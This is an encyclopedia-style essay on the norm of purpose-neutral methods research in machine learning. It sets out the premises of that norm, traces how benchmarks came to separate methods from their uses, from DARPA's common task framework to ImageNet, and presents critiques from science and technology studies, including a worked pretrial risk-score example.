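# The Norm of Purpose-Neutral Methods Research in Machine Learning and Its Critics

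## What it means to call a machine-learning method purpose-neutral

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which computers learn from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Much of its research produces methods, which are general procedures for learning from data. A method might be an optimiser, the routine that adjusts a model until it fits its examples, or a neural-network architecture, the layout of the model's adjustable parts. Researchers describe methods, and mostly judge them, apart from any one use. Purpose neutrality is the view that they are right to do so, and that people can develop and judge a method without considering what anyone will use it for. Philosophers, ethicists and scholars of science and technology have argued against this view on several grounds, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how far it holds for their own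 research.

### Methods, tasks, benchmarks and applications

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag tumours in scans. The task specifies the problem, which is to label each scan "tumour" or "no tumour". The dataset is a set of past scans that radiologists have already labelled. The application is the software in use at the hospital, with its patients, staff and budget. To build the software from the dataset, the developers need a method, and they most likely took it from a paper about something else.

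Researchers usually show that a method is good by testing it on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset, task and score used to compare methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that a research community has to adopt the combination as its shared basis for comparison. The method with the best score is then called the "state of the art" on that task. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reduces the procedure to splitting the data in two, letting model builders do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part.

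In *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) use the term "methods-driven" for research that designs algorithms based on their performance on standard benchmarks, and they regard it as the mainstream of the field. Three benchmarks alone (ImageNet and MS COCO for images, and the OpenAI Gym for agents that learn by trial and error) drew 26,000 citations in 2023. Application-driven research starts instead from a practical problem, in farming or medicine for instance, and judges success by the criteria of the people who have that problem. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lists such work as a separate topic, alongside optimisation and deep learning.

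When a paper contains both a method and an application, it takes some thought to tell which is the contribution. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in effect asks its authors to consider whether the application could be swapped for another without loss. If a paper tries out a new classifier by sorting people by ethnicity, the author could sort birds instead and lose nothing, so the application is incidental. In a paper on reconstructing a person's face from a recording of their speech, the application can't be replaced this way, so it is not incidental.

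### One procedure for tumours and for faces

The case for treating methods as separate from uses is easiest to see in the mathematics. Suppose a developer has n examples. Each consists of an input x_i and the right answer y_i. The model is a function f_θ whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. A loss function L puts a number on how bad the prediction f_θ(x_i) is when the right answer is y_i. Learning, in its standard form, means choosing θ to minimise the average loss:

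(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this empirical risk minimisation. For a yes-or-no question, a common choice of L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. The optimiser computes which way a small change in each parameter would lower the average loss, moves all the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Low average loss on the training examples guarantees little by itself, because error on new data can be very different, as the textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) warns. Benchmarks therefore keep a separate test set.

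For the hospital, x_i is a scan, stored as a grid of brightness values, and y_i is 1 if the radiologist found a tumour. For a border agency, x_i is a photograph from a camera at the crossing, also stored as a grid of brightness values, and y_i is 1 if the face belongs to someone on a watch list. The same code runs on both. A proof that the optimiser settles on a minimum covers both cases if its assumptions about L and f_θ hold in both. An engineer who moves from the hospital to the border agency may need to change little more than the folder from which the program reads its images.

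Purpose does enter when somebody chooses the examples, the labels and the loss. A hospital that considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a false alarm can multiply the loss on missed tumours by ten, and a border agency may weigh its two kinds of error differently. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, locates the moral content of such systems in these choices, since an employer who turns hiring into a classification problem keeps only what the loss function captures. A defender of purpose neutrality can accept all of this and reply that whoever designed the optimiser only offered a way to minimise whatever loss the hospital chose.

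### The argument in four premises

"Neutral" is a slippery word here. It can express at least four different claims, and people who call a method neutral rarely specify which they have in mind. Set out as the premises of an argument, they are:

1. Generality: the method works on any suitable data and objective.
2. Neutral standards: people can judge the method's merit without judging a use.
3. Even effect: the method does not favour harmful uses over good ones.
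4. User responsibility: whoever chooses the use answers for it.

The conclusion is that authors and reviewers may leave purposes aside. For reviewers, this rests mainly on the claim that methods can be judged by standards that don't depend on purpose. If a score on ImageNet settles whether a new architecture beats the old one, a reviewer need not consider its use at borders. For authors, the conclusion rests on three other claims: that the method comes with no particular purpose, that publishing it does not make harm more likely, and that others are responsible for any harm that does occur.

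The third step is weaker than it looks. Suppose that present uses of machine learning together do good worth B and harm worth H, and that a new optimiser raises both by the same fraction g, so that its effect is even. The net change is g(B − H), which is a gain only if B was already larger than H. An author who is reassured by even effect must therefore also believe that the field as a whole does more good than harm, and TMLR tells its authors that researchers can no longer simply assume this.

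Practitioners do hold these premises, often several at a time. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, including four university researchers. One academic had developed a new way to optimise models and described it as "a general procedure" with potentially endless domains of application, which nearly restates the premise of generality. Asked about worrying uses, he could think of nothing beyond what anyone could already do with any machine-learning algorithm, a version of the premise of even effect. An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations put final responsibility on the client who deploys the service. The sample was small and partly recruited through existing contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common such views are, but they do show that some practitioners make the argument themselves.

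### How each premise can fail alone

The premises are logically independent, so a critic who refutes one has left the other three standing.

Some methods are not general. A model with the laws of fluid flow built into it predicts flows well but is useless for tumours. Anyone can still score it against known solutions without asking whether the air is moving over a wind turbine or a missile, and its narrowness neither makes it better suited to missiles nor makes its author answerable for them. Generality also comes in degrees, and researchers misjudge it in both directions. Rolnick and colleagues give the example of Fourier Neural Operators, which researchers developed for the equations of fluid flow and others now use to sharpen climate data and predict the properties of materials. They also report that a random forest, a simple and much older technique, outperforms the highly regarded Vision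 Transformer on many satellite-image problems.

Neutral standards can fail even for a very general method. Rolnick and colleagues compare two jobs that both count as image classification. Mapping land cover from satellite pictures means processing huge areas, often on limited computers, so it is important to keep computation low. Counting animals in wildlife photographs feeds ecological models, so the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty can be essential. Suppose two networks each label 93% of test images correctly, but one runs with little computation and is overconfident, while the other needs much more computation and estimates its uncertainty accurately. They would tie on a benchmark that counts correct labels, yet the first is better for the mapmakers and the second for the ecologists, so neither is better until the job is specified. Publishing accuracy, computation and uncertainty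 side by side lets users weigh them for their own purposes, but a reviewer who has to decide whether a method improves on its rivals still needs some way to weigh them.

A general method may not benefit all its users equally. A method that learns to generate convincing pictures of any object or person from only five photographs would be general, and researchers could score it by how lifelike its pictures are. But a film studio with a consenting actor can take thousands of photographs, while an impersonator has only the handful he finds online, so the method would help the impersonator more. TMLR raises a similar concern about new adversarial attacks, techniques for altering an input so that a model misreads it, which might give malicious people an advantage unless defences accompany them.

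Of the premises, user responsibility depends least on the method itself. Another engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. He did not see how he could have stopped the harm, since he had not made the gun. If the customer had mentioned the guns before the sale, the machine would have been just as general, its quality just as easy to measure, and it would have been no better suited to guns than to drainpipes. But the seller would have known about the guns, and most people would say that he shared some of the blame. Similarly, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) connects a general reluctance to hold the creators of general-purpose AI liable, where their systems have substantial lawful uses, with the difficulty of foreseeing what customers will do. Presumably,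 that reluctance should shrink where foresight is easy.

In open-source software, the same premise has a different basis. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) reports that the Free Software Foundation opposes licence terms against use in torture, partly because nobody could enforce them. This argument about control leaves open whether a programmer who cannot control a use may still be wrong to make it easier.

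People also defend finished applications as neutral, though with fewer arguments to draw on. Quinn and Colaner, in *Deepfakes and the Value-Neutrality Thesis*, discuss FakeApp, a program that let people with little technical skill put one person's face on another's body in a video. Its creator maintained that it would be wrong to condemn the technology. A face-swapping program lacks the generality of an optimiser, so the case for its neutrality has to rely much more on user responsibility.

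### Neighbouring ideas

Purpose neutrality is distinct from value-freedom, the idea that moral and political values play no part in research, though the two are easily confused. A researcher can reject value-freedom and keep purpose neutrality. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers line by line for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They found performance treated as a value in 96% of them and generalisation in 89%, and they argue that these values have political consequences. Someone could agree and still see no reason to ask whether a given optimiser will be used in a hospital or at a border. Conversely, a reviewer might hold that moral values have no place in judging whether a result is true, yet refuse on moral grounds to help publish a surveillance method.

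Other writers make different distinctions. Lampo, Mancarella and Piga (2020), in *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms*, distinguish the dependence of science on its history and society from the dependence of an algorithm on its programmer's choices. Even if both exist, they don't settle whether an author must think about uses. Dougherty, writing about the theory of computation, separates the argument that theory is too abstract for ethical questions from the stronger argument that its results have no ethical content. Purpose neutrality is closer to the argument from abstraction, which Dougherty rejects because abstracting already involves choosing which features of a situation to keep. Dougherty answers the stronger argument by citing theoretical results that do have ethical content, such as the proofs about what fair algorithms can and cannot achieve.

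Purpose neutrality is also distinct from political neutrality, which concerns what a finished chatbot tells people about subjects such as abortion or an election. Companies could use the same purpose-neutral training method to build an even-handed chatbot or a partisan one.

Dual use is the capacity of one piece of research to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which governs submissions to conferences on language processing, extends the term beyond deliberate misuse to include harm from a system that works as intended and harm from one that gives wrong results. In both senses, dual use is a fact about the research, while purpose neutrality is a view about what authors may do given that fact. Two people can agree that a method is dual-use but disagree about whether its author should examine the harmful uses closely or may treat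 all its uses as the users' responsibility.

### A mostly tacit norm

Birhane and colleagues remark that explicit arguments for the neutrality of machine learning are rare in print. Their evidence for the norm consists mostly of omissions: 68% of the papers they read mentioned no societal need, 98% mentioned no possible harm, and none explained the omission. Some researchers may have believed every premise of the argument for neutrality, while others may have left these subjects out because space was limited and no reviewer asked about them. The papers also date from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before the big conferences began to ask authors about societal impact. Parts of the norm have since appeared in official text. The clearest example is from NeurIPS, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, which tells authors that they need not discuss how a generic algorithm for optimising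 neural networks might speed up the making of deepfakes.

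## How machine learning came to separate methods from their uses

The NeurIPS rule on generic optimisers put into writing the decades-old habit of separating methods from their uses. The habit grew out of several changes. Engineers came to prefer prediction to explanation, funders asked for scores they could interpret without help, and a doctoral student put a collection of datasets online. These changes had different motives, but each made it easier to work on a method without knowing what it was for. Historians have studied them but have written little about purpose neutrality itself, so how much each one contributed is partly guesswork.

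### Cybernetics as a science of everything

The ambition to serve every field with one set of ideas is older than machine learning. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, grew very fast between 1943 and 1970. A cyberneticist could use similar equations to describe a thermostat that switches off the heating in a warm room and a hand that slows down as it nears a glass, since both correct themselves by feedback. Bowker (1993), in *How to Be Universal*, examines how cyberneticists supported their claim to be producing a new universal science, which some made more boldly than others. Sociologists call a person or laboratory that everyone must go through to get what they want an "obligatory passage point". Bowker describes the cybernetic strategy as its complement, a "distributed passage point". Roughly, cyberneticists took the same tools into many fields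 instead of making every field come to them.

The resemblance to a modern optimiser is clear, but the historical link is uncertain. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces the roots of machine learning to the cybernetics of the 1940s. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces them instead to applied statistics and to engineers working at the edges of established disciplines. Cyberneticists hoped to learn something true about how animals and machines work, an aim that many of the engineers in Jones's account did not consider necessary.

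### Prediction without explanation

From the late 1940s, engineers wrote programs to read the numbers printed on cheques and to pick out tanks and planes in reconnaissance photographs. They called the work pattern recognition, and military and intelligence agencies paid for much of it. In the early 1960s, for example, engineers at Philco, a division of Ford, worked on recognising features in photographs for the US Army.

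A program can learn to tell tanks from trucks in two ways. It can model how each kind of vehicle produces images, then work out which kind more probably produced the image in question. Or it can skip the modelling and look for any function that gives the right answer as often as possible. The first way becomes very hard when the input has many parts. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236, and no one can collect enough examples to estimate how probable each form is. Vladimir Vapnik, who worked on these problems at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in the 1960s and 1970s, later called the first approach realist, because its goal is to find the law behind the data, and the second instrumentalist, because its goal is only to find a function that works. He credited the second with much of the success of pattern recognition.

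Giving up explanation made methods less dependent on their subject matter. An engineer who models how a tank comes to look as it does from the air has to know about tanks, shadows and camouflage, and can't use the resulting model to read cheques. Searching for a function that agrees with the labels requires much less of this knowledge, and the engineer can repeat the search on any other labelled images. According to Jones, most researchers in pattern recognition had stopped caring by the late 1960s whether neural networks worked like brains. One of them, Laveen Kanal, attributed the field's successes to turning problems of perception into problems of classification.

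Even so, a researcher could prefer prediction and still care a great deal about use. Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, had worked as a consultant in the 1970s, predicting pollution in Los Angeles for the Environmental Protection Agency and identifying ships for what he called "spook agencies". In 2001 he urged statisticians to judge models by how well they predict, and guessed that 98% of academic statisticians did otherwise. David Cox, one of the most eminent of them, replied that he distrusted formal ways of choosing a model that ignored the broader objectives. But Breiman also wanted research to stay connected to practical problems, and later wrote that the most important advances in statistics came from involvement in hard problems in other disciplines. The preference for prediction made it possible to separate methods from uses, but did not by itself make the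 separation routine.

### Why funders wanted a single score

Researchers in artificial intelligence, meanwhile, were getting money on easier terms. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the field's history using 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of 90,000 papers. The main patron was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, whose first head of computing believed in funding people rather than projects. For decades, DARPA gave a few elite universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions.

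Proposals to DARPA had to show military relevance. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford recalled in 1989 that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about the military, and that DARPA's staff found their attempts so silly that the staff wrote the justifications themselves. These went to DARPA's front office but were not included in Stanford's copies of the proposals. If Feigenbaum remembered correctly, the researchers proposed the methods, DARPA's staff supplied the military purpose, and the researchers never saw what the staff had written.

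This generosity left DARPA with no good way to tell whether the research was working. A history commissioned by the agency describes programme managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to judge what they were paying for and watched speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness. Similar trouble had arisen in the 1960s, when John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed research on machine translation, found it prone to "glamour and deceit", and brought American funding for it close to zero. Funding dried up again in the late 1980s, this time across artificial intelligence, after companies had promised far too much for programs that reasoned from hand-written rules.

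Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way to fund research despite these suspicions. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared datasets, beginning with speech, and judged the programme by teams' error rates on them. One early speech dataset, TIMIT, contained recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. In the full version of the scheme, which the linguist Mark Liberman named the common task framework, every team trains on the same public examples, and a referee scores the results on examples that no team has seen.

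A single score solved several problems for a funder. Officials could read it even if they could not follow the science. Researchers could not easily inflate it with a good presentation, and a falling curve of error rates helped Wayne persuade his own sponsors to keep paying. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. The scores also changed how researchers worked. Church recalled that those who at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour.

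DARPA still picked tasks, such as translation and target recognition, because they were useful to soldiers or companies. But once an official had picked the task, contestants only had to lower the error rate, and they could do that without any opinion about the use. Sponsors could even ask for generality, since a general method is useful to an agency that can't foresee which language it will need next. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) describes a speech programme run by the research agency of the US intelligence services, which planned to give teams data in many languages "to force a general approach" and then test them on a surprise language with little time to prepare.

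Scholars disagree about how new this was. Koch and Peterson treat DARPA's intervention as the turning point, as do Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. But Freiesleben and Zezulka also mention Bill Highleyman, who had outlined many of the same principles by 1959 in his thesis on handwritten characters and who mailed his dataset to other researchers. Hardt dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and says they fell out of use in the 1970s, then returned in the late 1980s. By this account, DARPA revived and funded an old practice. Koch and Peterson's interviewees included the officials who had introduced the evaluations, and these officials may well remember their own part as decisive.

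### Flowers, digits and a protest

The machine-learning community also had its own reasons to want benchmarks. It had formed within artificial intelligence around a series of workshops that began in 1981. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts that by the late 1980s its members wanted a more rigorous way to measure progress. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began to collect datasets, and in 1987 he let anyone download them. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, quotes the researcher Pat Langley, who said the collection, now known as the UCI repository, caught on quickly because it was easy to use and let people compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. Aha's collection had no hidden test set or referee, and it came out before the first version of TIMIT, which was released in December 1988,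 so the habit of benchmarking probably had at least two sources.

Langley argued in 1988 that a method's success in several natural domains is some evidence of its generality, though he also recommended artificial data for understanding why a method works. The repository made it easy to test methods across natural domains. A researcher could run a new classifier on flower measurements and census records in the same day without becoming an expert in either subject.

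The Iris dataset, the most popular in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, contains measurements of 150 irises from three species. The botanist Edgar Anderson took the measurements for his work on taxonomy. Ronald Fisher published them in 1936, mainly to develop a statistical technique for telling groups apart, and he had applications in eugenics in mind. Tens of thousands of researchers have used the data since, most of them with no interest in taxonomy. The file lists only four measurements and a species name for each flower, so its users can ignore both the botany and the eugenics.

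*Datasets* describes a culture that treats ignorance of the subject as almost a virtue. Researchers with a record score in translating Chinese into English may point out that none of them speaks Chinese. This makes some sense, because people who don't know the language can't have tailored the method to its peculiarities, just as a doctor who doesn't know which patients got the drug can't favour them. But this culture also rewards researchers for staying away from the people who will use the method.

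In 2012 the researcher Kiri Wagstaff objected to this way of working in *Machine Learning that Matters*, which she presented at ICML. *Machine Learning as Engine Design*, a critical reply from that July, reports that she took the popularity of the UCI datasets and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as a sign that the community did not care about real applications. The reply calls her mention of Yann LeCun's league table of MNIST results ironic, because LeCun had just presented hardware for analysing video in real time and kept the table only as a service to others. It adds that many researchers at such conferences were trying to make a real difference in important areas.

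The protest and the reply could both be right, since people may care about applications and still publish the results that reviewers know how to compare. The engine in the reply's title is a good image for a purpose-neutral method, because the same engine can drive an ambulance or a troop carrier, and its designer may care very much which one it drives. Twelve years after the protest, Rolnick and colleagues still found methods-driven research to be the mainstream, and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that the field judges empirical contributions mainly by a single number on a well-known test set.

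### How strangers compare methods without agreeing on aims

Suppose one researcher wants to find tumours and another works for a border agency. Even if they dislike each other's plans, they can find out whose method is better at a task. They need to agree only on the components of a benchmark, which Freiesleben and Zezulka list as a quantity to predict, a dataset with a fixed split, a way to score errors and a public ranking. Each researcher trains a model on the training part and computes its average error on the test part, for example by counting 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which this average is a good estimate of the model's error on new data of the same kind, and none of them depends on what the predictions are for. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be random draws from one population, and there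 must be enough of them.

In February 1999, LeCun's table listed error rates of 12% for a simple linear classifier, 1.1% for a support vector machine (a technique Vapnik helped create) and 0.95% for a neural network called LeNet-5. The standard test set has 10,000 digits, so the last two differed by about fifteen errors, which might be due to luck in the choice of digits. But readers didn't have to decide what intelligence is, or what reading machines are for, to see that the linear classifier performed worst.

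Earlier researchers in artificial intelligence had lacked such a procedure. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, both founders of the field, disagreed about whether intelligence came from logic or from many interacting parts, and neither had a result that could persuade the other. McCarthy spoke of "separate empires". Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with getting the field past disputes like this, giving it clear signals of progress, and letting it absorb new talent quickly.

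From 2006 to 2009, the Netflix Prize opened recommendation research to 5,169 teams, which made 44,014 submissions. Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. A contestant using the pseudonym Simon Funk popularised matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Other researchers had proposed the technique for recommending films in 1998, but the leaderboard made its advantage obvious. Netflix never used the winning algorithm it had paid for, but the contest still advanced recommendation methods and prompted academic work for years.

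It is less clear how well a score predicts performance on other data. Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The order matters most to an outsider choosing between two methods, so this is good evidence that leaderboards are useful, at least where the new data resemble the old. The order can change when the data differ more. Support vector machines rivalled neural networks on handwritten digits in the 1990s, but neural networks later clearly beat them on ImageNet.

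### ImageNet and the narrowing of the field

ImageNet began as a database of photographs sorted under English nouns. About 49,000 online workers from 167 countries labelled the pictures, and from 2010 to 2017 its creators ran a yearly competition on part of it. The best-known version has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). It is not entirely clear why the organisers chose exactly these categories, but vision researchers at the time wanted to make progress on problems with many similar classes, and dog breeds provide many. DARPA had picked tasks that somebody needed done, whereas a large part of the ImageNet task's appeal seems to have been its difficulty for existing methods.

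In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with a far lower error rate than its rivals. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this result as the widely acknowledged start of the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and notes that three pioneers of the technique later called it the catalyst. Koch and Peterson argue instead that deep learning won because it gained the most from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. Technology companies could pay for both, and they began to displace government as the outside power that steered the field. The two accounts are partly compatible, since AlexNet's win may have been when people noticed what data and computing power could do.

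Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. According to the summary of their work in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), several older approaches, including support vector machines, faded quickly around 2014. They argue that benchmarks mostly reward accuracy, which deep learning can achieve through scale, so the safest way to publish is to improve slightly on what already works. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) treats the change as value-laden. The preference for prediction has meanwhile spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that deep learning has grown faster than scientific output as a whole since 2015, while linear and logistic regression, which researchers use to estimate how much each factor matters, have stagnated or fallen behind.

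### When the method is also the product

By 2018 some companies were starting with a method and then looking for a use. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) describes a meeting at an applied research laboratory in New York where staff were trying to think of a product that would show off a new technique, multi-task learning. One senior researcher told the others that the objective was "subjective". This was only one laboratory, but its approach follows naturally from training researchers to choose whatever task best displays the method.

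Pretrained models changed this relationship. Developers first train a model on a large, general dataset, and users then start from its parameters and continue training on their own data. For example, a network trained to classify ImageNet's photographs can learn to distinguish species with far fewer examples than an untrained network would need. The researcher now gives the user the result of running a procedure on particular data, as well as the procedure itself.

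A hospital that takes an optimiser from a paper still chooses its own examples, labels and loss, but one that downloads a pretrained model also takes on choices that somebody else made, perhaps for a contest in recognising dogs. The ImageNet Roulette project demonstrated the danger when it applied a model trained on the full ImageNet database to pictures of people, with results that *Datasets* calls grotesque. Outsiders may also be able to reconstruct personal data from a trained model's parameters, whereas the description of an optimiser contains no personal data.

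With large language models, the research result itself became the product. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is one of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples of benchmark-driven engineering, alongside AlexNet. The GPT-3 paper made a claim about method, that a sufficiently large network trained to predict the next word can take on new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI began selling access to the model that year. Customers sent their text to the company's computers and did not have to build anything from a published recipe as the hospital did with its optimiser. The people who had developed the method were therefore also running it, and could set terms for its use.

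Researchers who don't know each other also find it harder to compare their work. *From inference to prediction* describes the years from 2015 to 2021 as a first wave, in which outsiders could in principle replicate reported models. In speech recognition, where DARPA's evaluations began, companies now train on private data, and no major open benchmark supplies enough data to compete with them. When one company's model outscores another's, the cause may be a better method or only more data and computing power, and outsiders often can't tell which.

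Researchers still publish the older kind of method, such as optimisers and architectures that anyone can run on any suitable data. Historians have barely begun to study what happened to other methods. Koch and Peterson's main narrative stops in 2021, before most people had used a large language model.

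## What abstraction from use leaves out: the critique from science and technology studies

The premise of generality holds that a method works on any suitable data and objective, but it takes a great deal of work to make them suitable. Before anyone can run the optimiser on a hospital's archive of scans, someone has to choose which scans to include, get the radiologists to agree on what counts as a tumour, and pick a score by which to judge the result. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make science and technology and how these shape society, have described this kind of work in many settings. They argue that people make a method general one place at a time, and that it seems general by itself only because its description leaves this work out.

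*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. Their engineers had assumed different electrical standards, and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it. Electric current behaves the same way in France and West Africa, so in one sense the technology was general, but it worked only where people had already set up the right sockets, meters and billing.

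In machine learning, the task serves as a standard interface between methods and uses. Once somebody has expressed a problem as classification, any better classification algorithm seems to apply to it, whether the question is who will default on a loan or who will make a bad employee. Few researchers would deny that somebody has to prepare the data first, but critics make the more serious claim that this preparation changes the problem, so success in one application is poor evidence of success in another.

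### What the experts did not mention

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did long fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Knowledge engineers got these rules by questioning a specialist and translating the answers into code. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy, summarises her findings. The engineers relied on a single expert, interviewed that expert instead of observing them at work, and treated what they heard as universal knowledge.

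This procedure misses whatever the expert does without noticing. A doctor who explains how she recognises meningitis will list the symptoms, but she may not think to mention that she takes a case more seriously when an experienced nurse looks worried. Expert systems were known to "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning they worked well within a narrow range and failed abruptly outside it. Their builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe traced it partly to the builders' unspoken assumptions about what knowledge and work are. She noticed that when they described their own jobs, they also left out much of what they did.

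Roy disputes part of her analysis and puts more of the blame on the formal languages the engineers had to write in. Any such language commits its user to a view of what exists and how to reason about it. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since an engineer could more easily spend a month on the ward than avoid writing rules. In both explanations, the program lacks something that made the expert good at her job.

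Machine learning addresses part of this complaint. The developer no longer needs the doctor to explain her knowledge, because a model can learn patterns in her past decisions that she could not have described. But it can learn only from what somebody recorded. If radiologists labelled scans while looking at each patient's history, their labels reflect knowledge that is not in the scans, and a model given only the scans cannot use it.

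### A vocabulary that fits everything

In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) tried to explain how researchers in artificial intelligence came to see very different activities as alike. He had taken a doctorate in the field at MIT in 1988 before moving into social science, and he attributed much of this habit to the field's vocabulary. In a program, "planning" had a narrow meaning, roughly that the machine assembles a list of instructions and then carries them out. Applied to people, it could mean any behaviour with some order or aim. Researchers could build a working program using the narrow meaning and still rely on the broad one to treat medical diagnosis and a shopping trip as instances of the same problem. They might develop a technique for undoing bad choices in a program that tells stories, reuse it in one that designs products, and eventually turn it into a general-purpose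 algorithm that mathematicians could study without mentioning stories or products.

Researchers call each such area of activity a "domain". *The Logic of Domains* (Ribes et al., 2019) describes this division of expertise as an organising principle of computing projects and science policy. Calling medicine, law and geology domains suggests that some technique belongs to none of them and can serve them all. Doctors and geologists then count as having local knowledge, and computer scientists as having general knowledge, before anyone has checked how much the fields' problems have in common.

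Agre also found it very hard to object from inside the field. Someone who doubted that people act by planning had to write a program that outperformed the planning programs, and if they succeeded, others would call the new program a kind of planner.

His account is personal, as he acknowledges, and it concerns a field that did not yet judge most of its work by benchmark scores. If a classifier misses half the tumours in the test scans, its score will show the failure, however loosely its designers describe it. But loose vocabulary can still hide a gap between the label and what people care about. A model trained on arrest records may predict arrests very well, and if its developers call this predicting "crime", the benchmark score will not reveal the mistake.

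Agre's own work partly supports both sides. He filled notebooks with small episodes from daily life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal while he washed up, because he wanted to model routine activity without plans. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, then published a paper on Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising. Other researchers cited it widely, and Agre attributes part of its popularity to a change in military strategy towards autonomous battlefield robots. Ideas that came partly from washing dishes therefore interested people who wanted military robots, as the premise of generality would lead one to expect. But applying the ideas to war also took work by other people, since military funders and researchers had to agree that the battlefield was the kind of unpredictable environment that suited such programs.

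Agre's remedy was the critical technical practice of his title. Researchers would keep building systems but treat persistent technical failures as possible symptoms of a confused idea. He did this with Pengi, which viewed its whole world from above as if from infinitely far away, and concluded that it had kept one of the confusions he had hoped to remove. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) presents critical technical practice as a proposal to understand artificial intelligence as philosophy in mathematical form, shaped by metaphors that could have been different.

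### A risk score moves to another court

Selbst and colleagues apply the argument to machine learning, particularly to fairness research. Their running example is the pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court hearing. A judge sees the score when deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. They list five "traps", mistakes designers make by leaving the social setting out of the description.

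| Trap | The mistake | An example with risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair | Designers model the score but not the judge, who may ignore it |
| Portability | Reusing in one social setting a tool built for another | One court adopts a score built for a different court |
| Formalism | Reducing a contested idea to a formula | Equal error rates stand in for justice |
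| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people change their behaviour once the tool arrives | Defendants answer the questionnaire dishonestly to lower their scores |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer is a technology | Nobody considers releasing non-violent defendants by default |

The portability trap bears most directly on generality. Suppose a city court develops a risk score, and a rural court adopts it after retraining the model on its own past cases. Each court's model flags 100 defendants a year as high-risk, of whom 40 would miss their hearing if released. By any benchmark that counts correct predictions, the score works equally well in both courts.

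In the city, however, 30 of the 40 would miss the hearing because they were hiding from the court, and ten because they had no transport. In the countryside, where the courthouse is an hour away and there is no bus, the numbers are reversed. Detaining all 100 people prevents 30 deliberate absences in the city and ten in the countryside. A free ride would have brought the other 30 rural defendants to court without locking anyone up. The records list every absence as a failure to appear, so a judge sees the same label for city defendants, who were mostly hiding, and rural defendants, who mostly had no transport.

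Transfer learning and domain adaptation are techniques for moving a model from one setting to another. Selbst and colleagues reply that these techniques represent a change of setting only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, meaning how often each kind of input occurs with each outcome. In the example, this distribution could be identical in both courts. The missing fact was the reason for the absence, which neither the features nor the labels included.

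A defender of generality could reasonably reply that the rural court can record why people miss hearings, use deliberate absence as its label, and run the same optimiser again. That would be an improvement, and nothing in the method prevents it. But somebody at the court has to suspect that the reasons matter and then collect them, perhaps for years, before the optimiser can use them.

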